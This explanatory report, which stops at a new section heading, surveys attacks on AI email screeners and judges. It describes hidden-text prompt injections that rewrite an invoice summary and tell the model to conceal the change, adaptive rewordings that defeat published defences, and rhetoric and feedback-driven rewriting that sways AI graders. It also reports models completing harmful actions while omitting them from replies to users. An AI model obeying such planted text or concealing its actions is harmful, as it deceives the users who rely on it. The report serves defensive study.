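# Attacks on the AI filters and advisors people use to screen persuasion

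## What does an AI screener do, and why would a persuader attack it?

An AI screener is a system that reads content before a person does and blocks, flags, summarises or comments on it. Spam filters have blocked messages for decades, mostly by matching words and senders. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can do all four because it can identify a message's argument and what the sender wants the reader to do. An AI advisor is also a screener when someone consults it about an incoming message. The defender is the person or group using the screener to avoid manipulation. The attacker is anyone who wants to change the defender's beliefs or actions in a way the defender would not endorse.

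Suppose a widower in his seventies gets a long email from a woman he met at a charity lunch. She praises his generosity, dwells on how rarely his children visit, links to a news story about heirs who spent an entire estate in two years, and urges him to see a solicitor this week and leave his house to the charity. The email could instead have tried to influence his vote, or asked him to pay a builder's invoice into a new account. An AI assistant with access to his inbox reads the email first and reports to him. What he learns about the email depends on which job the assistant does.

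If the screener blocks the email, the recipient won't know that anyone wrote unless he checks a quarantine folder. That is fine if the sender is a fraud, but if she is sincere and the charity is real, the block is a false alarm that he won't discover without checking that folder.

If the screener flags an email, he gets the full text with a warning attached. Flagging also affects how he reads other emails, since those without a warning now look as if something has checked them.

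A summary replaces the text with a few lines. The recipient learns that an acquaintance has proposed a bequest. He avoids the flattery, but he also misses the odd turn of phrase that might have made him suspicious. He can't tell what the summary left out without opening the original, which the summary was meant to save him from doing.

Advice goes further, since the assistant tells him what to make of the proposal, perhaps after looking up the charity and the tax rules. He may decide without reading the email. Advice hides mainly the evidence, including which pages the assistant consulted, which it skipped, and how close the call was.

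Real assistants combine these jobs. In each job, an attacker who can steer the screener's verdict gains control over whatever the defender has stopped checking. A screener is compromised if an attacker can steer its verdicts, even if no one has altered its software.

### Why people expect to need one

Before there were capable chatbots, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, imagined systems into which anyone could type a conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for it. People could then not join any discussion, online or off, without risking their values. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, opened an essay on persuasion tools with that passage and a reply from the blogger Benquo, who wondered whether most people already live in such a world. Benquo suggested that without trusted filters, people would sensibly dismiss sophisticated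 arguments and go by whether the speaker seemed friendly. On this view, people without a filter judge by group loyalty rather than with an open mind. Kokotajlo himself predicted that persuasion tools and defences would both improve, and that collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively so.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argued that a short encounter with an untrusted stranger should not easily change what someone does in important matters, because humans evolved among other humans who stood to gain by manipulating them. Barnes still gave a 15% chance that a strong form of AI persuasion would become feasible at least a year before AI that can plan over long horizons. In the strong form, people who know that the AI may lie to them talk to it for as long as they like, and about half come away trusting it above their other sources. Barnes gave 30% each to companions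 and assistants that gain a weaker influence over people across months, and called these numbers "very made-up".

For screeners, the most important part of Barnes's argument is timing. Truth-tracking filters can protect people who adopt them before powerful persuasion arrives. If people wait, whoever controls the persuasive systems may also be able to co-opt any attempt to certify an AI as truthful. In Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, a short video can overwhelm a viewer's judgement, and people need protective filters to stay sane.

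No experiment has found anything like that video, but the measured effects are large enough to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade people, mostly on questions of UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

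The advantage seems to have come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. People were not catching the falsehoods, and they could hardly have checked 37 claims in a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. That is a strong reason to use an AI screener, which could at least try to check them.

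The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team followed up with participants five to ten months later, which fits Barnes's evolutionary argument rather well. But an attacker who wants a single act does not need the belief behind it to last, because a payment takes a minute and a vote or a signature on a will is over in a day.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether conversations with AI led people to act. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition, under their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Supplying information about the issue changed attitudes the most, but it was the weakest of eight approaches at producing signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a prompt that combined all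 the techniques). Other approaches included helping people plan exactly when and how to act, and building from small commitments to larger ones. A screener that only checks facts would miss much of this, because a message can urge someone to act today without making a false statement. However, signing a petition takes little effort and the participants were in a paid survey, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily a stranger's email could get someone to rewrite a will.

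### Two pictures of a screened life

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a short story in which automation goes wrong slowly. Every machine pursues results that people will judge to be good, and the results keep looking good while people lose control. A reader asked why AI propaganda had not already driven everyone in that world mad. Christiano answered by describing his daily life there. By the time he looks at a message, automated systems have usually read it and can tell him what effect it is meant to have, so he can decide whether to read it and how to respond. He ignores strangers. People who want his attention typically put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so even an attack that his systems recognise too late costs the sender something. He compared forcing information on someone to shooting at them. People today seldom encounter physical systems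 that nobody regulates or answers for, and people in his imagined world seldom encounter such messages.

Christiano thought filtering was the smaller part of this arrangement and that much of the protection would come from reputation and liability. He conceded that the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though he didn't think it was especially hard in principle. Wei Dai doubted that any filter could tell a patient manipulator from an honest friend, and the two argued at length over whether a screener can match an attacker as capable as itself.

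*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, is closer to something a programmer could start building. It proposes, among other things, "rhetoric highlighting", a layer over the browser or word processor that underlines passages that persuade by misleading. The software splits a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetches the relevant parts of any work the text cites, runs classifiers for faults (insinuation, selective quotation, loaded language), estimates how much each fault matters and shows only those worth the reader's time. Hovering over a highlight brings up a one-line explanation. The obstacle is cost. At five model calls per sentence, an hour's reading uses about three million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least one dollar and possibly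 hundreds, which is too much for constant use but reasonable for a text with high stakes or many readers.

A second set, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), adds "guardian angels", which monitor the user's own conduct instead of incoming mail. The software tracks what the user is typing, to whom and under what pressure, and looks for signs of haste or fatigue. Its responses escalate from a faint visual cue to a question, then to an explicit warning or, if the user has agreed to it, a message to someone they trust. (A separate proposal by the writer Gwern is also called "guardian angels".)

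Each would give the widower quite different help. Christiano's systems would tell him that the email aims to get him to a solicitor before he has talked to his children. Rhetoric highlighting would underline the remarks about the children and check whether the news story supports what the woman wrote about it. A guardian angel might stay silent until he began drafting a letter to the solicitor late at night, but it could step in even if she had made her case by telephone, which an inbox filter would miss. Forethought also noted that such tools are closely related to "fallen angels", which constrain or manipulate the user's choices, but its sketches concentrate on the benign versions.

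### Why go after the screener

The obvious reason to attack a screener is that it is in the way. Another is that people follow advisors even when they have reason not to. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI chat systems that steered people towards sponsored products. Even when the products were explicitly labelled "Sponsored" and the researchers had told participants to expect promotion, 55.5% picked a sponsored product. The label and warning together lowered the rate by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. When the models were told to hide their persuasive intent, the rate was lower, at 40.7%. These participants were shopping and had not engaged the AI as a guard. Still, a compromised screener comes with no label, and its user has chosen it in order to rely on it.

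Kokotajlo's essay adds that an attacker who obtains a copy of an AI can try input after input on it until one works, which nobody can do with a human target. The attacker often doesn't need to steal a copy, because they can download the same open model or subscribe to the same product. Popular screeners are also more valuable targets than any individual, because a message that gets past one widower's assistant may get past the assistant of everyone who uses that product.

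### Instructions and content in one stream

Language models also have a weakness that older software mostly fixed. A model takes in one long sequence of tokens and produces a likely continuation. For the widower's assistant, that sequence contains the developer's standing rules, the widower's request and the text of the email. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give each part a different authority. But the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model likely to respect the different levels of authority but doesn't guarantee it. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no separate input for data. To summarise an email, a model has to process its meaning, including any orders it contains.

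Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An injection is text placed in content an AI reads, which the AI follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A command addressed to the user is not in itself an injection. For example, the woman's email urges the widower to see a solicitor, and a good summary will report that. Her plea becomes an injection only if the assistant mistakes it for his instruction and books the appointment.

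A content attack works through false claims, rhetoric or framing, without giving the AI orders. It calls for a different defence from an injection. Checking who wrote a text and whether that person may instruct the assistant helps against an injection but not against a content attack, because the screener has to weigh what outsiders write even if it takes no orders from them. Some texts fall between the two. A line stating that the widower's bank has already vetted the charity is a claim in form, but the sender may mean it to end the inquiry, as an order would.

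### Four routes to a compromised screener

An attacker can put instructions in the email, perhaps in text that a human reader cannot see, and the assistant follows them as though the widower had typed them. The attacker can also give the assistant reasons to judge the email harmless, or give the pitch the features that the assistant associates with honest mail. For any of these, the attacker only needs to be able to send the widower a message.

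If the assistant checks claims before it reports, the attacker can keep the attack out of the email and put false information where the assistant will look, such as a charity website with invented accounts or a planted news story. Such a page is a poisoned source, and an assistant that relies on it can reach a false conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

The remaining route is to alter the screener itself by changing its stored memory of the user, its training data or its operator's standing instructions. This usually takes more access, but some assistants save parts of what they read, so a message can plant something that affects how they judge later ones. The email about the will may then contain nothing that an unaltered screener would object to.

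## Can a message give orders to the AI that reads it?

Yes, and the user may have no way of noticing. Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) described this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it, including data theft, against products already in use. A year earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had coined the term "prompt injection", which also covers direct attacks, where the user types the rogue instruction.

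### How an email changes its own summary

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney followed one such email through a test summariser at the security company Forcepoint. An Outlook add-in read the email. A script joined the headers and body into one string, added a short instruction to summarise it, and sent everything to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The add-in then displayed the model's reply.

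The recipient saw an ordinary business email of 537 characters, with an invoice amount, a deadline of 21 August 2026 and a contact's name. The model received 1,009 characters, because the email's HTML, the code that lays out a message, also contained 472 characters of white text in size zero. This hidden text was a plain-English notice to the summariser that presented a different amount and date as the authoritative record and the visible text as a superseded draft. It included an instruction to mention neither the notice nor the draft. The only trace on screen was a slightly wider gap above the sign-off.

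Gibney tested a clean version and an injected version of the email ten times each. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the contact's name and the August deadline. The summaries of the injected email all left out both details. They put the invoice at EUR 46,200, more than five times the real amount, and gave a date of 3 September at 14:00. None of them mentioned that the email contained two conflicting accounts. In the widower's case, the same method could reduce an email about his will to a line about a charity newsletter.

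The ten-out-of-ten result is weak evidence of how often this would work elsewhere. Gibney tested one message on one model and deliberately left out every recommended safeguard. The model also ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its replies, so the ten runs were nearly repeats of a single run.

This version would have failed if the script had passed on only the text that Outlook displays, because the hidden passage would never have reached the model. An attacker would then have to put the order in the visible text, where a careful reader could spot it. But many people use a summary so that they don't have to open the email, and they would be nearly as unlikely to see a visible order as a hidden one.

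### What attackers are sending

Criminals have been trying this since at least July 2025, when *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company analysed a phishing campaign that targeted both the reader and the reader's assistant in the same message. The email had a password-protected attachment, which security software often can't look inside, and gave the password in its body so the recipient could easily open the file. It also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then open it because their own assistant had recommended it.

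Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden block of text that told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. In another case, hidden text in a job applicant's CV told an AI screening tool to rate the candidate ten out of ten. Barracuda did not say how widespread the October campaign was, and finding such an email shows what its sender hoped for but not whether any assistant obeyed.

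Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, seldom see injections that give orders, and put them at less than 1%. Far more often, attackers pad a scam with harmless-looking hidden text so that an AI filter will class it with ordinary mail. One fake cloud-storage notice contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero type. A health-insurance scam contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's filter caught both emails. Bertiger and Wescott call this padding prompt injection too, but it gives the AI no orders, so it counts here as a content attack.

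The padding is common. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reported more than a million phishing attacks that used it. Bertiger and Wescott suggest that orders are rare because developers now guard against them by default. They also point out that few people yet have an AI managing their mailbox. If the second reason matters more, orders will become common as these assistants do, and the October campaign may be an early case.

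### Teaching the model to ignore orders

Some defences help the model tell the user's instructions from everyone else's text. With marking, the software puts labels around the email, alters its text in a recognisable way (called spotlighting), or repeats the user's request after it. A detector is a separate model that reads the email first and labels it clean or injected. Developers can also train the main model on many injected documents and reward it for continuing the user's task.

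All of these defences can do well against a fixed list of attacks. But a real attacker can watch an email fail and rewrite it. Researchers call an attack adaptive when it responds to the particular defence in this way. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's aim. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers reached 100%.

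*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a convincing explanation. All these defences judge whether a text resembles a known injection, but the attacker chooses the wording. The team's automated search found a way round each defence. To get past marking, it presented the order as urgent data that the assistant had to process. To get past a detector that had learned to spot commands, it rephrased the order as a noun phrase instead of a command. To get past a model with special training, it wrote the order as a first-person account of work already done.

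On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420 cases.

RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, instead has the model reason before each step about whether the step follows from the user's request. During training, a simulated attacker earns extra reward for injections unlike those it has already found, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one kind of attack. The model has to finish the user's task as well as reject the attacker's, since otherwise it could score well by refusing everything.

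The team tested RETA with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI handles simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other, and no single kind reached 10%.

These are good results, but an attack counted as successful only if the AI used its tools to complete a planted task, such as sending money. The correct response in RETA's test is obvious, because nobody who asks for a summary wants a bank transfer. Gibney's invoice is harder because a summary should state the amount, and whether EUR 46,200 is the right amount depends on which part of the message the model treats as the real email.

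*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) came closer to a screener's problem by measuring how often a model that has correctly solved a school maths problem switches to a wrong answer after receiving hostile material. Hostile follow-up messages in a chat still worked 18% of the time on versions of a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to resist them. The same attacks worked 53% of the time when presented as retrieved documents. A model that resists attacks in conversation may therefore do much worse with an email or a web page. Training on documents cut the success rate of document attacks from 65.5% to 6.1%.

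Even that improvement may not carry over to a screener. The maths model had already worked out the right answer before the attack, so it could resist by keeping that answer. A screener has no earlier answer to keep, because the attack is already in the email when it first reads it. Maths problems also have correct answers that trainers can use, while there is no single correct summary of an email.

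### How the newest models score

Leading commercial models are harder to fool than these small ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the AI carried out a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user, so every success involved a misleading reply, if only by omission. The competition did not test whether attackers could make an AI misdescribe a document.

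Developers publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the main figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) gave figures from the June card for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. In a test that allowed 200 attempts at each scenario, adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

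In September, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 called it the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

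Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures for how well the model's defences held up under sustained attack.

Those figures matter because an attacker can keep trying. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic results reported by Narisetty and colleagues. Since a phisher can practice on the same product the target uses, the success rate after many attempts is a better measure of the danger than the rate per attempt. The drop in success rates from Opus 4.5 to the models of mid-2026 looks like real progress, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

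The best scores may also not apply to the model that reads someone's email. Cost was the main obstacle to Forethought's always-on tools, and it pushes developers of everyday screeners towards small, cheap models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models of varying age and size on command-line tasks that involved reading files containing injections. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

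The same researchers tried several defences on a set of especially vulnerable cases, where attacks had succeeded 58.2% of the time. Separate safety classifiers, designed for chat, lowered the rate only to about 44%. Warnings in the model's instructions lowered it to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their legitimate tasks. For a cheap summariser, careful instructions may help more than a separate classifier, at least until an attacker adapts to them.

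### Checks in ordinary code

A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine configurations in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, using more than 20,000 attacks. They tested direct injection, in which the attacker is the chatbot's own user. They put three secret codes in the standing instructions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An attacking system built on the same model tried to extract the codes. Each round, it sent ten messages, kept the five that had come closest and rewrote them.

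Every single defence that relied on the model eventually broke:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for known attack patterns, with a second model as a detector | 39 |
| A rule against revealing the codes | 49 |
| Labels marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| An explicit ranking of the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions | 277 |

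Each defence leaked very little for a long time, then leaked almost everything in one round. None had broken completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were. All of them combined leaked only fragments in 5,000 attacks.

One check worked without help from other defenses. It used ordinary code to compare each reply with the text of the instructions and block any reply that repeated part of it. The researchers found no leaks in 15,000 attacks, because an attacker's wording can't change how the code compares strings. However, they also detected leaks by searching for exact strings, so a reply that spelled a code backwards would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The result is therefore good evidence that the filter blocks verbatim copies, but weaker evidence that the secrets were safe.

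A summariser has no such list of forbidden strings, because nobody can list in advance every false thing a summary might say. Code could run a narrower check that each amount, date and name in the summary also appears in the text the recipient would see. That would have caught Gibney's EUR 46,200 but not the omitted deadline, since every summary leaves something out. It also wouldn't catch an assistant calling a fraudulent email urgent.

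### Limiting what the assistant may do

Narisetty and colleagues use the term "out-of-band" for defences meant to limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the model. These defences put a separate program between the model and its tools. When the model tries to send a message or pay a bill, the program checks that action against a policy and can block it.

A system called CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a stranger's email can't authorise a payment. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and blocked every injection of the kind it covers.

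Narisetty and colleagues tested another such system, Progent, on parts of the same benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Because Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, the researchers also designed an attack to make that model approve the malicious action. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they acknowledge that one handwritten attack on one weak model is a mild test. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

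Such defences suit an assistant that might be tricked into emptying a bank account. But a screener does most of its harm through what it tells a person, and the same paper leaves that out of its threat model, which sets out what a defence protects and what the attacker can do. The threat model covers the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of data the assistant can reach, and a false summary threatens neither. Narisetty and colleagues say that limiting actions "does nothing" about a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary, and they note that CaMeL's designers list preventing such harms as a non-goal. They expect the gap to grow as people act on more text written by AI.

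Tests that count only actions can make a summariser look safer than it is. In the Progent experiment's simulated office tasks, no attack succeeded, even without a defence. In one task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments, and the model provided it, ignoring an order planted in a calendar entry to email a security code to an outsider. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that small models often resist injection when their task is only to read and report. But the model would have had to interrupt its task to take the extra action in the planted order, whereas it could follow Gibney's order for a different summary without departing from its task.

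The division between acting and telling isn't sharp. A screener that quarantines mail is acting, and fixed rules could stop it from deleting or forwarding anything, or from saving a stranger's instructions in its memory. But no rule can keep the email from influencing the verdict, because the verdict is about the email. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an assistant that must read a message and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. They consider such tasks, where an outsider's text has to determine what happens, the deepest open problem in the field.

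The current defence is to have the user approve the action, and Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of approving things and that an attacker can target their judgement too. The invoice attack that Barracuda described works even if the assistant can't make payments, because the assistant lists the new bank details as a priority and an employee makes the transfer. Requiring her approval helps only if she checks the new details without relying on the summary, for instance by ringing the supplier on a number she already had.

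## Can a screener be talked into passing a bad message?

A message can also sway a screener's judgement without giving it any orders. The woman who wants the widower's house could mention that a solicitor has already approved her wording, or praise the fairness of whoever is reading. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from studies of AI judges, models that score or classify other people's text, much as a screener rates emails for manipulativeness. These judges mark maths homework, review scientific papers and look for flaws in code.

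### Rhetoric added to wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on maths because rhetoric should make no difference to whether a solution is right. They took problems from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes, and asked 14 AI judges to score them from 0 to 5. Then they added seven kinds of persuasive language: claims that an expert had checked the solution, claims that most people agreed with it, claims that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, flattery, pleas of hardship, requests for credit for effort, and appeals to the judge's identity as a logical model.

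The team's headline figure, an average rise in score of up to 8%, comes from one technique on one benchmark with GPT-3.5, the oldest of the commercial judges, whose average score went from 3.88 to 4.19. Across the four judges the paper reports in detail, the average rise ranged from 0.9% for pleas of hardship to 3.6% for appeals to the judge's past verdicts. These averages leave out every case in which the score didn't rise. GPT-4o's average never rose by more than 4.2%. It fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and claims of majority support lowered it on all six benchmarks.

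Combining two techniques worked better than using one, raising one mid-sized judge's scores by up to 10.6%. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave inflated scores more often than the 8-billion version. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

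The judges were also lenient before anyone added rhetoric, giving these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but it is a much larger error than any the rhetoric caused.

### Newer judges

Those judges are now old, and tests of newer ones disagree. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they mostly marked answers down for irrelevant cues. A wrong or irrelevant appeal to authority cut the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10. That drop is hard to reconcile with how the team chose the altered answers, since they kept only those that a GPT-4o judge had scored at least 9.

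Two studies tested whether players could talk AI referees of role-playing games into allowing forbidden moves. *CriticaLLM* (2026) tried eleven styles of persuasion, including begging, joking and lying about the rules, and the referee usually refused. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) found that how easily a referee gave in depended strongly on which model had written the player's speech. A screener that resists persuasion written by one model may therefore do worse when another model writes it.

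*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, is much less reassuring. Nine frontier models judged whether texts were toxic, unsafe or written by AI, among other things, and then faced objections to their verdicts. Scripted objections changed the verdict 25–71% of the time. When another AI wrote the objections and adapted them over ten turns, the verdict changed 62–91% of the time. Where the researchers knew the right answer, most changes were from a right verdict to a wrong one.

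These rates exaggerate the danger to an email screener. The researchers chose borderline items, turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, and let the persuader keep arguing, whereas an email normally gets one reading. After a single scripted objection, GPT-5 changed its verdict 32% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%, while trivial changes such as asking again altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The most effective opening was to claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which changed about 27% of verdicts and would be easy to include in an email.

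Some assistants do talk to strangers, and the longer exchanges matter for those assistants. According to EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, Meta admitted in June that attackers had used simple social engineering to make its AI support assistant give them access to Instagram accounts.

Better models probably reduce the problem but don't solve it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts, but only 12–15% of the verdicts from much stronger MiniMax models.

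### Rewriting with the judge's feedback

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a less crude attack than a stock line of flattery. An AI agent could rewrite a scientific paper's abstract, discussion and account of earlier work, but couldn't change the data, proofs or results. It submitted each draft to an AI reviewer, read the reviews and revised again, for up to eight rounds. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a point. The success rate was 79.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4% against GPT-5-mini.

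Some of that gain may be deserved, since clearer writing improves a paper. On a subset of papers, an agent that revised without any adversarial aim achieved more than half as large a gain. But other changes were plainly spin. A reviewer had criticised one paper for using only two datasets. The rewrite called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", the reviewer then listed this as a strength, and the paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

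Adding praiseworthy features worked more reliably than explaining away faults. The reviewer rated the strengths higher in 86.1% of rounds, but it also rated the weaknesses as more severe in 31.6%. Sometimes it did both and the score still rose. *BadScientist* (2025) similarly found that AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers and still recommended acceptance. The woman writing to the widower might therefore leave in the pressure to act this week and surround it with a charity number, sensible tax advice and a kind word about his children. If his screener gives him only a verdict, he could miss a concern that it had correctly identified.

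A screener's explanation might not reveal what changed its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on superficial cues that their explanations didn't mention.

Better presentation stopped raising scores at around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had concrete gaps in its experiments. The attack also depended on seeing the reviews, and rewriting a paper once after a single round of feedback succeeded only about 30% of the time. A phisher could get that feedback by practising on the target's screening product, and may not need the exact model, since edits tuned to one reviewer also worked on others.

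### Why small shifts matter

Changing a screener's scores by a few per cent can let through many more manipulative messages, because a screener that blocks or flags has to turn its score into a yes or no. Suppose a screener scores messages from 0 to 100 for manipulativeness and passes anything below 50. The scores of an attacker's messages follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The cut-off is one standard deviation below that average, so the screener's evasion rate, the share of these messages that pass, is 16%. If rhetoric lowers the average to 56, the cut-off is only 0.6 standard deviations below it and 27% pass, about 70% more than before.

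| Average score of the attacker's messages | Share that pass | Chance that at least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 58% |
| 58 | 21% | 70% |
| 56 | 27% | 80% |
| 48 | 58% | 99% |

A two-point shift is proportionally similar to the effect of the strongest single technique Hwang and colleagues tested. A twelve-point shift is about the average gain Yang and colleagues achieved. The last column assumes that the five scores are independent, but five versions of the same pitch would tend to score alike, so the real chance would be lower.

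The defender could move the cut-off to 46, which would bring the evasion rate back to 16% for messages that average 56. But if honest messages average 35 with the same spread, the share of them wrongly flagged would rise from 7% to 14%. The widower would then lose more of his real mail because of the attacker's rhetoric, even when the attacker's messages were blocked.

### Rewording a false claim

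A fact-checking screener has to find evidence and then compare the claim with it. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, measured the effect of rhetoric on each step separately. They had a small language model reword claims using 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two collections whose evidence comes from Wikipedia.

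The researchers first tested the fact-checker's verdicts when it had the correct evidence. Rewording the claims reduced its accuracy from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER and from 89.4% to 72.6% on FEVEROUS. Most of the damage was to true claims. The checker rejected 39.2% of the true claims it had originally accepted on FEVER and 44.9% on FEVEROUS, but it accepted only 7.0% and 3.9% of the false claims it had originally caught. Rhetoric chosen at random is therefore a poor way to get a lie past a checker that has good evidence, though it could cause many false alarms for honest people who write colourfully.

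Without evidence, the checker accepted more than 30% of the false claims. An attacker who could test every rewording and pick the most damaging one succeeded with 75.9% of false claims on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS, even when the checker had the correct evidence.

The team measured how much of the correct evidence appeared in the search's top five results. Rewording reduced that share by 17.4 percentage points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS with a keyword search, and by 8.0 and 12.1 points with a search that matched meaning.

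Vague wording did the most harm to both the search and the checker. Replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months", or "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season", left the search with fewer exact terms to match and the checker with less to contradict. Vague wording got 38% of false claims on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS past a checker that had the correct evidence, and it cut the keyword search's success by an average of 54 points. Repeating parts of a claim fooled the checker fairly often but barely affected the search. Attacks on someone's reputation and changes of subject got less than 5% of false claims past the checker when it had the evidence.

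Some of the vague claims may no longer have been clearly false, because the team kept a technique if its rewordings preserved the original label more than 80% of the time. The checkers were small models, with at most about eight billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how a leading commercial screener would perform. The split between the two steps is more likely to carry over, because even a strong model can't use evidence that its search hasn't found. Later sections cover the separate problem of false evidence.

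### Claims that someone has already checked

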